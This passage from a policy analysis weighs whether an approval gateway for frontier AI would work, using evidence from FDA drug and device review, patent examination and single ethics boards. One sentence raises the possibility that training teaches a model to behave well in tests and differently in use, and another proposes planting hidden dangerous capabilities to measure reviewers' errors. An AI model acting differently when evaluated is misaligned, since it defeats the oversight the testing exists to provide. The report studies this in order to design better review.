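All of this assumes that reviewers weigh both errors as society would. Two cases in Carpenter and Ting (2007), *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, show why drug reviewers might not. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An epidemiologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) linked it to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. The other case is the late arrival in the United States of the heart drug alprenolol, a beta-blocker. One critic estimated that the delay caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, but did not use a rigorous statistical method, and Carpenter and Ting knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted the figure. Doctors could count the patients who took Vioxx, but it was difficult even to identify the people whom a missing drug might have saved.

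Uneven blame for errors can make a reviewer much more cautious. If a false approval does nine times the harm of a false rejection, the reviewer should approve any AI model with less than a 10% chance of being unsafe. If the reviewer bears the full blame for false approvals but only a tenth of the appropriate blame for false rejections, that threshold falls to about 1.1%. Instead of refusing a model outright, this reviewer can ask for another test, which has the same effect and is easier to defend. Carpenter and Ting describe an earlier theoretical model in which the regulator always accepts a good product eventually, so its false rejections are all delays. A frontier AI model may be obsolete within months, so a long enough delay is close to a refusal.

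Applicants, by contrast, press for faster approval. The FDA estimated in 1992 that companies might earn an average of $10 million for each additional month a drug was on the market. Patient groups also pressed for faster approval in the 1990s, particularly for HIV drugs, and the FDA began to accept indirect measures of benefit that gave quicker but less conclusive evidence. Carpenter and Ting expect disease advocates to care most about wrongful rejection and delay, and consumer safety groups to care most about bad approvals. The balance between these errors therefore depends partly on which side has better access to the regulator.

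It is unclear which pressure would dominate at an AI gateway. A lab whose launch is delayed knows what it is losing and can complain to the White House, so at least some false rejections would be visible, though the people who might have benefited from the model are as hard to find as the alprenolol patients. The public may never trace a cyberattack to the model that made it possible, so a false approval could go unnoticed. The usual prediction of excessive caution therefore seems weaker for AI than for medicines, at least until the first disaster that people can clearly attribute to an approved model.

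### What developers choose to test and submit

A gateway also affects the submissions it receives. Carpenter and Ting had reliable data on the clinical development of 16,723 compounds, of which companies submitted only 2,789 to the FDA. The companies had abandoned the others or left their status unresolved.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model this choice in *Research and the Approval Process*. A developer pays for research, the results are public, and each result changes the estimated chance that the product is good. The developer profits from approval whether or not the product is good, while the evaluator gains if an approved product is good and loses if it is bad. The evaluator approves once the estimate rises to an upper threshold, and the developer gives up once it falls to a lower one.

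The evaluator can have three levels of power in the model:

- The developer makes one take-it-or-leave-it request. The evaluator approves as soon as approval is no worse than refusal, so the developer stops testing at exactly that point.
- The evaluator can keep asking for more evidence. It demands a higher standard, because the developer pays for the research, and the developer gives up sooner.
- The evaluator commits to a standard before the research begins. It picks one between the other two, because a slightly lower bar persuades the developer to keep testing after bad news.

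An invented example shows how much the giving-up point matters. In it, half of 100 products are good. The evaluator approves a product when its estimated chance of being good reaches 80%, and developers give up when that chance falls to 20%. The evaluator then approves half of the products, including 10 bad ones, and developers abandon 10 good ones. If the approval standard rises to 90% and developers still give up at 20%, the evaluator approves only about 4 bad products, and developers abandon about 11 good ones. But if the stricter standard also makes developers give up at 30%, they abandon 20 good products. Most of the added loss comes from developers giving up earlier, and it doesn't appear in the gateway's records because nobody submitted those products.

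Committing to a standard is always better for both sides than leaving it open. This supports the request that investors and executives made to the White House for clear rules, since under an informal process the government can always ask for one more test. Whether a committed evaluator does better than the weakest evaluator, which leaves control with the developer, depends on how expensive research is and how much harm delay does. If research is free and delay does no harm, a committed evaluator makes no errors, while leaving control with the developer produces too many false approvals. When research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better with the developer in control, because a powerful evaluator sets too high a standard and developers give up too soon.

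That last result is easy to apply too broadly. In the model, social welfare is the developer's payoff plus the evaluator's, so it includes harm to the public only if the evaluator's losses include it. The developer also loses nothing from a bad approval. For an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, the evaluator's loss would have to be enormous, and giving up control would be justified only if testing were very expensive relative to that loss.

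Carpenter and Ting add private information, so the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does from the start. The firm can run up to two public experiments before it submits. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but it often cannot separate products just below its standard from those just above it, so it approves some bad products and rejects some good ones. The model also predicts that after short development, bad approvals are more likely for large firms, which can test cheaply. After long development, they are more likely for small firms, because the regulator takes a small firm's willingness to keep paying as a sign of quality.

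Carpenter and Ting tested this on FDA approvals. They treated major safety changes to a drug's label and withdrawal from a foreign market as signs of a false approval. Among large firms' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced firms had fewer apparent errors on both measures. The evidence for the opposite pattern after short development was mixed, and clear only in a subsample of 18 drugs. The study gives the theory moderate support at best, because it is observational and a label change can reflect a risk that nobody could have found earlier.

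Theory also predicts that expensive submissions increase false approvals, because the regulator takes a submission as a sign of the firm's confidence and becomes readier to approve. Requiring a huge safety file could have this effect at an AI gateway. But the file would be a weak signal of a frontier lab's confidence, because it costs very little compared with training the model.

### Carpenter and Ezell on an "FDA for AI"

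Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, later examined with Carson Ezell whether this kind of regulation suits frontier AI. Their paper, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. Firms follow the regulator's testing rules because they need its approval, and the tests give the regulator grounds for its decision. A firm with future products in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Most of the cost comes from the experiments, and little from the agency's decision.

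They list six conditions that help the system work for medicines.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An identifiable product | A molecule with a legal definition | Weak, because fine-tuning and added software change the risk |
| Identifiable firms | A known sponsor prepares each application | Partial: the main developers are known, but many others modify or deploy models |
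| Tests that measure risk | Familiar harms and large samples | Weak, especially for catastrophic harms |
| Visible testing | Outside hospitals and statisticians take part | Weak, with incomplete and inconsistent documentation |
| Visible development | Insurers and licensed doctors make secret sales difficult | Partial: large training runs need detectable amounts of computing power |
| A suitable industry and supporting institutions | A manageable number of firms, backed by medical professions | Uncertain, with professions and liability rules still immature |

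The first condition affects how useful evidence is, as well as when a new review is due. Evidence from thousands of patients is useful because they all took the same molecule. If companies alter a model in many ways, an incident with one version may be weak evidence about the others. An abandoned drug is also usually harmless, whereas someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some approvals should come before a large training run, which a gateway at release could not provide.

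Carpenter and Ezell regard the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can estimate its probability, whereas AI testers have to look for harms that have never happened and that perhaps nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. Better access to the model's internal workings could help with this, but they treat the methods for getting it as still emerging.

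Enforcement is the other main obstacle that Carpenter and Ezell identify. Even the FDA struggles with it. Five years after the agency approved a group of drugs in 2008, firms had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do follow-up studies. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable existed for AI. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell consider international coordination much more important for AI than for medicines because the harms could spread across borders.

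Two of the conditions may be easier to meet in 2026 than this suggests. Frontier labs are few enough for a regulator to track, and their training runs are too large to hide easily. Neither fact helps much with downstream modifications or with the tests themselves.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over drugs already on the market, added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could similarly build the knowledge that a later gateway would need. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a catastrophe during this learning period might be impossible to undo. European drug regulation gives some reassurance that competition between countries need not weaken standards, since it moved towards the stricter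 American model rather than the reverse.

Most of these problems would affect any evaluator. Poor tests mislead five private auditors as easily as one government office, and a veto mainly increases the consequences of acting on the results. The analysis is therefore a stronger argument against relying on approval than against having a single reviewer. Carpenter and Ezell ask in a footnote whether several bodies that communicate without strict coordination might be preferable, and they worry that strong uniformity would reduce what regulators can learn from one another.

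### What the models leave to measurement

These models are useful for testing the logic of an argument. Anyone who claims that a second reviewer makes releases safer, for example, has to specify whether the developer needs both approvals or only one. The models cannot show whether a real gateway for frontier AI would make good decisions, because nobody has supplied the numbers. The 10% error rates and the losses from delay used above are invented.

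An office could measure some of the missing quantities by giving the same set of models to two teams that did not communicate. Some of the models would be harmless, and others would have a dangerous capability that researchers had hidden in them. The results would show how often each team erred and how often both made the same mistake. They would be less informative about dangers that nobody knew how to plant.

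The models also leave out things that may matter a great deal. Henry and Ottaviani treat approval as irreversible, but a company can withdraw an AI system it hosts, though not one whose weights the public has downloaded. They also assign rejection a value of zero for everyone, whereas a lab could keep using a rejected system internally. Neither their model nor Carpenter and Ting's includes a rival whose product reaches the same users without review. If such a rival exists, stopping a dangerous AI system may prevent less harm than the calculations imply.

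## Quasi-experiments on drug, device and patent review

Drug regulators and patent offices have decided enough cases to provide some of the numbers missing from the models. The ideal test would randomly assign similar products to hurried or unhurried reviewers and count the mistakes. Agencies rarely run such experiments, so researchers look for quasi-experiments. These are events, such as a new law or a staff promotion, that change how an agency reviews some cases but not others, for reasons largely unrelated to the cases. If the two groups don't differ in other ways, comparing them is almost as informative as an experiment.

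The FDA is a single mandatory gateway because a company needs its approval to market a new drug in the United States. Only the US Patent and Trademark Office can grant a US patent, although an inventor can sell a product without one. Research on these agencies shows what happens when a central reviewer gets a deadline, more staff or fewer hours per case. It offers much less evidence on whether several reviewers would do better, because hardly any studies compare the two.

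### The 1992 user-fee law

Before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about the ones it rejected. Under the Act, companies paid fees to fund reviewers, and in return the FDA committed to review deadlines. Priority drugs, which treat conditions with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improve on existing products, got a deadline of six months. Standard drugs got 12 months, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997.

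No law requires the FDA to meet its drug review deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency promises to decide nine in ten applications on time. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that the agency takes this promise seriously because failure could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees, and because anyone can see a late decision, whereas the damage from a poor one may take years to appear. Once an application is late, deciding it no longer helps the agency reach its target, so there is less reason to hurry.

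Carpenter and colleagues analysed 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to see whether the deadlines changed the timing of decisions. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still pending would win approval. Under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, the chance peaked in the twelfth month under the 12-month deadline and in the tenth month under the 10-month deadline. Characteristics of the drugs themselves are unlikely to explain why the peak moved with the deadline.

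### Safety after approvals near the deadline

This bunching does no harm if the FDA would have made the same decisions anyway. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 by checking whether drugs later received a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. They reported such problems in 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline, compared with 3% of other drugs.

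The FDA then found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed many too, and released the raw data. The correction reduced the difference between the two groups' rates from nearly fivefold to threefold. The corrected rates amount to about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others, so reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably.

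The 2012 study extended the analysis to 337 drugs and more kinds of safety problem. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

| Later event | Drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
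| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| End of sales of a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The intervals follow from the study's standard errors. The interval for withdrawals is very wide because withdrawals are rare, so 6.9 is only a rough estimate.

Drugs with worrying trial results can take longer to review, so those still pending near a deadline may be riskier to begin with. To account for this, Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the firm's experience and the number of drugs already available for the same disease. They also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at a similar point in the review before the deadlines existed, when difficult cases would also have taken longer. This comparison supported the main result. The study is still observational, and an unrecorded difference between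 the drugs could explain part of the gap.

If the deadlines did cause the problems, they most likely did so by hurrying work at the end of the review. That is when the FDA settles the label, including its warnings and advice on safe use, and in a 2003 government survey FDA staff worried about rushing it. After the deadlines came in, the FDA was also less likely to consult an advisory committee of outside experts before approving a drug. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, finds that the FDA usually follows its committees' advice and tends to be more cautious than they are when it doesn't. Skipping a committee therefore removes something close to a second reviewer, although committees can't block an approval.

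The FDA's side never accepted the finding. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper omitted obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. When they reran the analysis with cleaned data and more controls, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's response to the 2008 study.

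Two studies from 2017 also disagree on whether medicines approved near a review deadline have more safety problems later. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% had a later safety event, and that the rate was significantly higher for medicines approved near a deadline. But Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline predicted neither boxed warnings nor withdrawals. According to a summary by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, there were 11 withdrawals and 30 boxed warnings in total. With so few events,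 the study could easily have missed a real effect. Downing and colleagues had more events to analyze because they also counted FDA safety communications, which are a milder sign of trouble.

It is therefore well established that deadlines cause approvals to bunch together, and fairly likely that the bunched approvals are somewhat less safe, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. All of this research concerns false approvals. The 2012 study left out drugs that the FDA did not approve, partly because the data were patchy. The study notes that rejecting a drug just before the deadline often returns the work to the company, at little risk to the FDA's reputation. A deadline could therefore cause hasty refusals too, and these studies would not have detected them.

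### Rushing without a legal deadline

Abolishing formal deadlines might not stop regulators from rushing approvals. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. They knew of no country that formally judged its drug regulators on year-end output. Approvals also rose in the last 10 days of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to finish pending work before a break or a new period.

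Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate is fairly precise, while the American one falls just short of statistical significance. In years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December, the December drugs had even more adverse effects, as one would expect if a heavier workload led to hastier reviews.

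Cohen and colleagues tested whether companies might be timing their riskiest applications to fall due in December. They calculated when the FDA would have decided each US application if it had kept exactly to its deadline. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than other drugs, which makes it less likely that companies' choices explain the pattern. Popular drugs also generate more reports because more people take them, but the US result remained after controls for market size.

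Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse event reports per drug, add 20% for the effect of rushing, and count the 7.6% of the added reports that involve a death. This assumes that the drug caused every reported death, although a report records only a suspicion. They acknowledge that they could not measure the benefits to patients. If regulators are normally too strict, a rushed decision might be closer to the right standard, though that would be a reason to relax the standard all year. One of their suggestions is to re-examine approvals made in busy periods.

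This suggests that removing a statutory deadline would not fully protect the depth of an AI gateway's tests. The office would still face time pressure from holidays, budget hearings and a White House that wanted to announce results.

### What faster review gained

The user-fee law made drug review much faster. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, report that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall, or between six and seven months per drug, to the law. Much of this gain came by 1997. That fits the queueing prediction that a modest increase in staff can sharply shorten a long wait, but it doesn't prove it, because the extra staff and the deadlines were introduced at the same time.

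Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years and caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The final version appeared as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008).

Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of earlier sales and converted it into life-years, rather than counting patients who lived longer, so the estimated benefit depends on how well the market for a drug reflects its value to patients. Their estimate of harm is deliberately pessimistic about drugs that the FDA reviewed under the law and that later left the market for safety reasons. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning, and those drugs accounted for most of the safety problems in the deadline studies.

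The margin could be narrower in monetary terms. A summary by Philipson and Sun puts the gain to society at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. At the least favourable ends of both ranges, the benefit exceeds the cost by only $1.4 billion.

Philipson and colleagues compared review under the law with slower review, while the deadline studies by Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved at different points in the review, so both could be right. On the corrected 2008 figures, about nine fewer drugs would have had a severe problem over 13 years if the 88 near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the others. Those nine could have hurt many people, but the faster reviews applied to far more drugs. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net benefits of deadlines may have been positive.

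The law's overall success is therefore weak support for a deadline without added funding. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and by 2008 company fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on new drug reviews. A statute that gave CAISI a 30-day deadline on its present budget would copy the law's use of deadlines, which may have caused harm, without the funding that paid for more reviewers.

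### Fewer hours per patent

The best evidence on the time spent per case comes from patents. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used the fact that the US patent office expects examiners to work faster as they rise in rank. Examiners get 19 hours per application on average, but each promotion cuts their allotted time by about 10% to 15%, so those at the top get roughly half as long as those at the bottom.

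Frakes and Wasserman tracked individual examiners through a series of promotions, so their results can't be explained by senior examiners having always been more lenient. After promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications, and that examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination times would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

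A promotion also brings higher pay, and it comes with experience, which might make examiners better at recognising valid inventions. The quality of the additional patents therefore matters, and Frakes and Wasserman found it to be below average. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that examiners wrongly granted more patents after promotion. An office that grants more applications will normally accept more borderline cases, so the extra patents would probably be below average even if all of them were valid. The drop in scrutiny makes wrongful grants a more convincing explanation.

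Patent examiners with too little time tend to grant applications because, as Frakes and Wasserman explain, the law presumes that an application meets the requirements when filed, and the examiner has to find a reason to refuse it. An AI law that let a developer deploy when time ran out would put reviewers in a similar position. A law that required the developer to prove safety first might lead a rushed reviewer to refuse more often. However, the FDA evidence suggests that the burden of proof isn't the only influence on reviewers' decisions. Companies have to show that their drugs are safe and effective, yet the FDA still issued a surge of approvals before its deadlines.

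Spending more time on each case also requires enough staff. An office at 80% utilisation that doubled its time per case without hiring would have 160% of the work it could handle. The estimate of 19 percentage points therefore supports hiring more examiners as much as it supports slower review.

### New kinds of device and stricter testing

A gateway may be slowest with new kinds of product. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer in FDA review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. This implies review times of about 28 and 21 months. Earlier research had found the opposite for drugs, where being early was an advantage. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

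Approval times had little to do with how new the technology was. This suggests that delays came more from uncertainty about how to review a new category of product than from difficulty understanding the device. Stern recommends that regulators publish guidance promptly and communicate better with firms, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Before the first model with a new capability arrives, frontier AI reviewers could likewise publish what evidence they expect. This would probably save more time for the first developer than for later ones, who can learn from earlier reviews.

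Long reviews may also discourage companies from developing products. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that, until recently, the claim that delays under Europe's device regulation reduced innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts. It describes a 2026 economic model in which a longer review leaves less time to sell a device under patent protection, because the patent's term runs from filing. In the model, giving makers of the highest-risk devices up to three extra years of protection would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. That figure depends on the modellers' choice of parameters, and the mechanism is weaker for AI because an AI model usually becomes obsolete long before a patent would expire.

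Despite these drawbacks, stricter testing may give buyers useful information. The United States has required more evidence than Europe for many devices, and Grennan and Town (2015) used this difference to compare the two systems in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They acknowledge that testing makes market entry slower and more expensive, but it can also reduce uncertainty about quality, and they found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements. The final version, published in 2020, became one of the main pieces of evidence in favour of strict review.

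This is also the closest any of the studies comes to comparing one gateway with several, since European manufacturers choose among private certifiers while American ones must satisfy the FDA. But the amount of testing differs too, so a benefit from more testing would appear in the comparison even if the number of reviewers made no difference.

Rogers (2023) found that strict review can be wasteful for more familiar products. The study compared types of device that the FDA moved to lighter review with types it did not move. Companies, especially small and inexperienced ones, produced more and better new technology in the deregulated types. More firms entered the market, and prices for the related medical procedures fell. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not significantly increase, though this doesn't rule out a small rise in such rare events.

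These results are compatible with those of Grennan and Town. In a later version of *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers concentrates on established devices of moderate risk, such as soft contact lenses, and accepts that the case for reviewing groundbreaking, high-risk devices before sale is compelling. For AI, the equivalent would be to review a new frontier model thoroughly and a minor update lightly. That depends on being able to tell which updates are minor, but small changes to an AI model can have unexpected effects and are harder to predict than small changes to a contact lens.

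### How far the evidence applies to AI

The findings about reviewers' behaviour probably apply best to AI evaluation. Reviewers in several countries hurried before dates that mattered to them, and American patent examiners checked less when they had less time. An AI evaluator with a deadline and a queue would face similar pressures, whatever it was testing. The benefits of extra staff should also apply, if the evaluator can recruit them.

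The size of the effects is much less likely to transfer. By the time a drug reaches the FDA, its maker has usually spent five to ten years testing it in people, and an application can exceed 100,000 pages. A review deadline limits how long the agency can study that evidence. At an AI gateway, the reviewer may have to produce much of the evidence itself, so a 30-day deadline also limits how much evidence exists. A short deadline could therefore do more damage to AI evaluation than it did to drug review. Running some AI tests in parallel would reduce the problem, but people would still need time to analyse unexpected results.

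An AI model is also less stable than a drug, as Carpenter and Ezell pointed out. The AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA clears have a stated medical purpose, but a general-purpose model has no such limit, and its developer may change it within weeks. If something goes wrong, it may be unclear whether the original reviewers missed a danger or the danger arose later.

Measuring the outcomes would be harder still. The drug studies relied on boxed warnings, withdrawals and large databases of adverse effects, and AI has no record of comparable quality. There are also too few frontier models. Suppose that models cleared near a deadline later caused serious trouble 15% of the time and other models 5% of the time, the same rates as in the corrected drug study. Researchers would need about 280 decisions, half of them made near a deadline, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A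 gateway with 16 submissions a year would take more than 17 years to reach that number, and by then researchers could learn little about the current models from the early ones.

A gateway could check whether its deadline cuts testing short, without waiting for an accident, by recording the day on which its testers made each serious finding. If most findings came in the first two weeks of a 30-day review, testers would probably miss little because of the deadline. If they were still making findings at the same rate on day 29, the office would have good reason to ask for more time or staff.

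## Records of institutions that centralised or tightened review

Unlike drug and patent review, American research ethics and English building safety have changed the number of reviewing bodies. US rules replaced many local ethics boards with one board for each study, and England replaced a choice of building inspectors with one national regulator. The European Union instead kept many competing certifiers for medical devices and made the rules stricter.

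### One ethics board for each study

In the United States, most research on people needs approval from an institutional review board, which checks the risks and whether participants will know enough to consent. Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted about 2,300 boards, most at universities, in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Each hospital in a trial traditionally used its own board, so a trial at 50 hospitals could need 50 approvals of the same plan. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn found too little evidence to estimate the burden of ethics review in general, but concluded that several local reviews of one study were likely to be burdensome.

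The National Cancer Institute set up a central review board in 2001 for its large late-stage trials. A hospital that joined no longer needed a full review of its own. The chair of its local board, or a deputy, only had to accept the central board's review, according to NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009).

Wagner, Murray and colleagues (2009), in *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board*, surveyed staff at hospitals that did and did not use the central board. Hospitals using it got approval 34 days sooner on average, and their research staff spent about six fewer hours on each trial. Each first review also cost $717 less in staff time. But the central board cost $161,000 a month to run, and its hospitals completed only about 148 first reviews a month, so it cost about $55,000 a month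 more than it saved. It needed about 225 first reviews a month to break even.

Hospitals chose whether to join, and only 60% of research staff and 42% of local boards answered the survey, so other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the gap. Wagner and colleagues did not compare the quality of the reviews, because no standard definition of quality existed.

More importantly, the 34 days cover only the local stage. The central board had to review the trial first, which took a median of 157 days in 2007, according to *Central Institutional Review Board (CIRB)* (Mooney, Goldberg and Wagner, 2009). Until 2009, the institute didn't let a trial start anywhere without the central board's approval, so hospitals that relied on their own boards had to wait for it too. Comparing the two groups therefore can't detect their shared delay.

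In May 2009 the institute let the central board work in parallel with the other steps before a trial's launch. It also agreed timetables with everyone involved and brought the trial's leaders into the board's meeting to settle questions on the spot. It did not add a second board. The median time fell from 95.5 days in 2008 to 45 days over the next nine trials. Nine trials is a small sample, but the slowest took 55 days, compared with 264 for the slowest in 2008.

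### What happened when a single board became compulsory

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring a single review board for most of the multi-site studies it funds in January 2018. A similar requirement in the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on human research, took effect on 20 January 2020, according to NIH's *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research*. Research institutions had warned that moving a study to a single board midway would be difficult and expensive, and the US health department exempted studies already under way (HHS, 2019).

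The mandate requires one board per study, but different studies can use different boards. It is therefore a good test of removing duplicate reviews, though not of giving one office a monopoly on review.

Single review boards are fairly quick. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* describes a web platform that hospitals and boards use to manage these reviews. The median board on the platform took 33 days to approve a study at its lead site, and 12 days to add each further site after that site applied. But in 2020, a median of 108 days passed between the first approval and a further site's application. Local offices took about 17 of those days to document their own checks, and the study's lead team took about 16 to prepare the application. The paper suggests that local researchers may have spent much of the rest working out their own institutions' procedures.

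An AI gateway that published only its review times could hide a delay of this kind. If a lab needed three months to prepare a submission and the office then reviewed it in 12 days, the published time would be 12 days, even though the whole process took more than three months.

Preparation got faster with practice. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a network of three experienced boards, the median time from inviting a site to receiving its application fell from 147 days in 2018 to 95 in 2021. The boards' own review of each application stayed at 12 to 14 days throughout.

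Direct comparisons with local review mostly favour the single board, but they are weak. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* describes a trial of flu vaccines in which the 13 sites using a shared board got approval in 81 days on average, against 121 days at the one site that kept its own. The shared review also cost more than the estimates for local review. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* found faster approval in heart trials that used a central board, but those trials were also more recent.

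Many hospitals kept reviewing studies they had formally handed over. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, summarise a 2022 workshop with people from 47 institutions, regulators and other bodies. Participants accepted that a hospital has to check its own staff, equipment and conflicts of interest, but said many hospitals went much further and in effect repeated the ethics review. This happened even in urgent COVID-19 trials, according to *ACTIV trials*.

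For simple studies, the single board can be more work than the system it replaced. The workshop found that most institutions approve low-risk research in under two weeks, so a single board saves little time while adding a good deal of coordination. Johnson and colleagues suggest applying the mandate only to studies with perhaps five or more sites, instead of two or more.

Evidence also suggests that central review saves little time if local reviewers continue as before. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked the approval of one brain injury study across Europe. Approval took a median of 98 days where one national decision covered every hospital, but 189 days where other hospitals then needed an extensive local review. Purely local review took 50 days. These figures compare different countries, so part of the difference may come from national habits.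 Even so, a government AI test added to several existing tests would probably save no time, so it matters which of those tests a gateway would replace.

A shared board can also have too few staff for its workload. The University of Cincinnati's board has reviewed trials for a national stroke network since 2014. In 2020 the network added an independent board to expand its review capacity. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review*, explain that a public university can find it hard to hire quickly when the workload rises.

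Researchers still disagree about the mandate's overall effect. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, disputes another researcher's claim that the mandate ended the delays from multiple boards, and cites a study in which the median time from the first planning call to central approval was 216 days. That figure probably includes a lot of preparation time, so it doesn't show that the board itself was slow, but it fits the other evidence that the mandate left much of the total time unchanged.

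### Whether local boards made worse decisions

Supporters of central boards also complained that local boards treated the same study differently. *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* notes that researchers have documented such discrepancies, and that the resulting changes can delay a study and make data from different sites hard to compare. Approval times in the European brain injury study ranged from one day to 535 days.

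Local boards sometimes agree. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that boards at 14 sites handled the plan for a study of hospital improvement in much the same way and approved it in 14 days on average. The researchers attribute this to the nature of the study and the materials they had prepared for the boards.

If two boards disagree about the same plan and no local circumstance explains it, at least one of them is wrong. A single board removes the disagreement, but it could be the one that was wrong, and it may miss local facts. Green and colleagues give the example of a treatment that is standard care in one region and unusual in another, so the risk of joining a trial that uses it differs between the two.

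The extra reviews sometimes achieved very little. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study at nine sites that generated more than 15,000 pages of material for ethics review. The study's essential procedures never changed substantially, and the reviews had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. But this was low-risk observational research with little danger to find, so it is much weaker evidence about what nine reviewers might catch in a risky drug trial.

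Nobody knows whether single boards protect participants better or worse. GAO found that the responsible agencies had never assessed how well ethics boards protect participants, partly because no validated measure exists. The agencies also inspect few boards. The health department's office for human research aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year.

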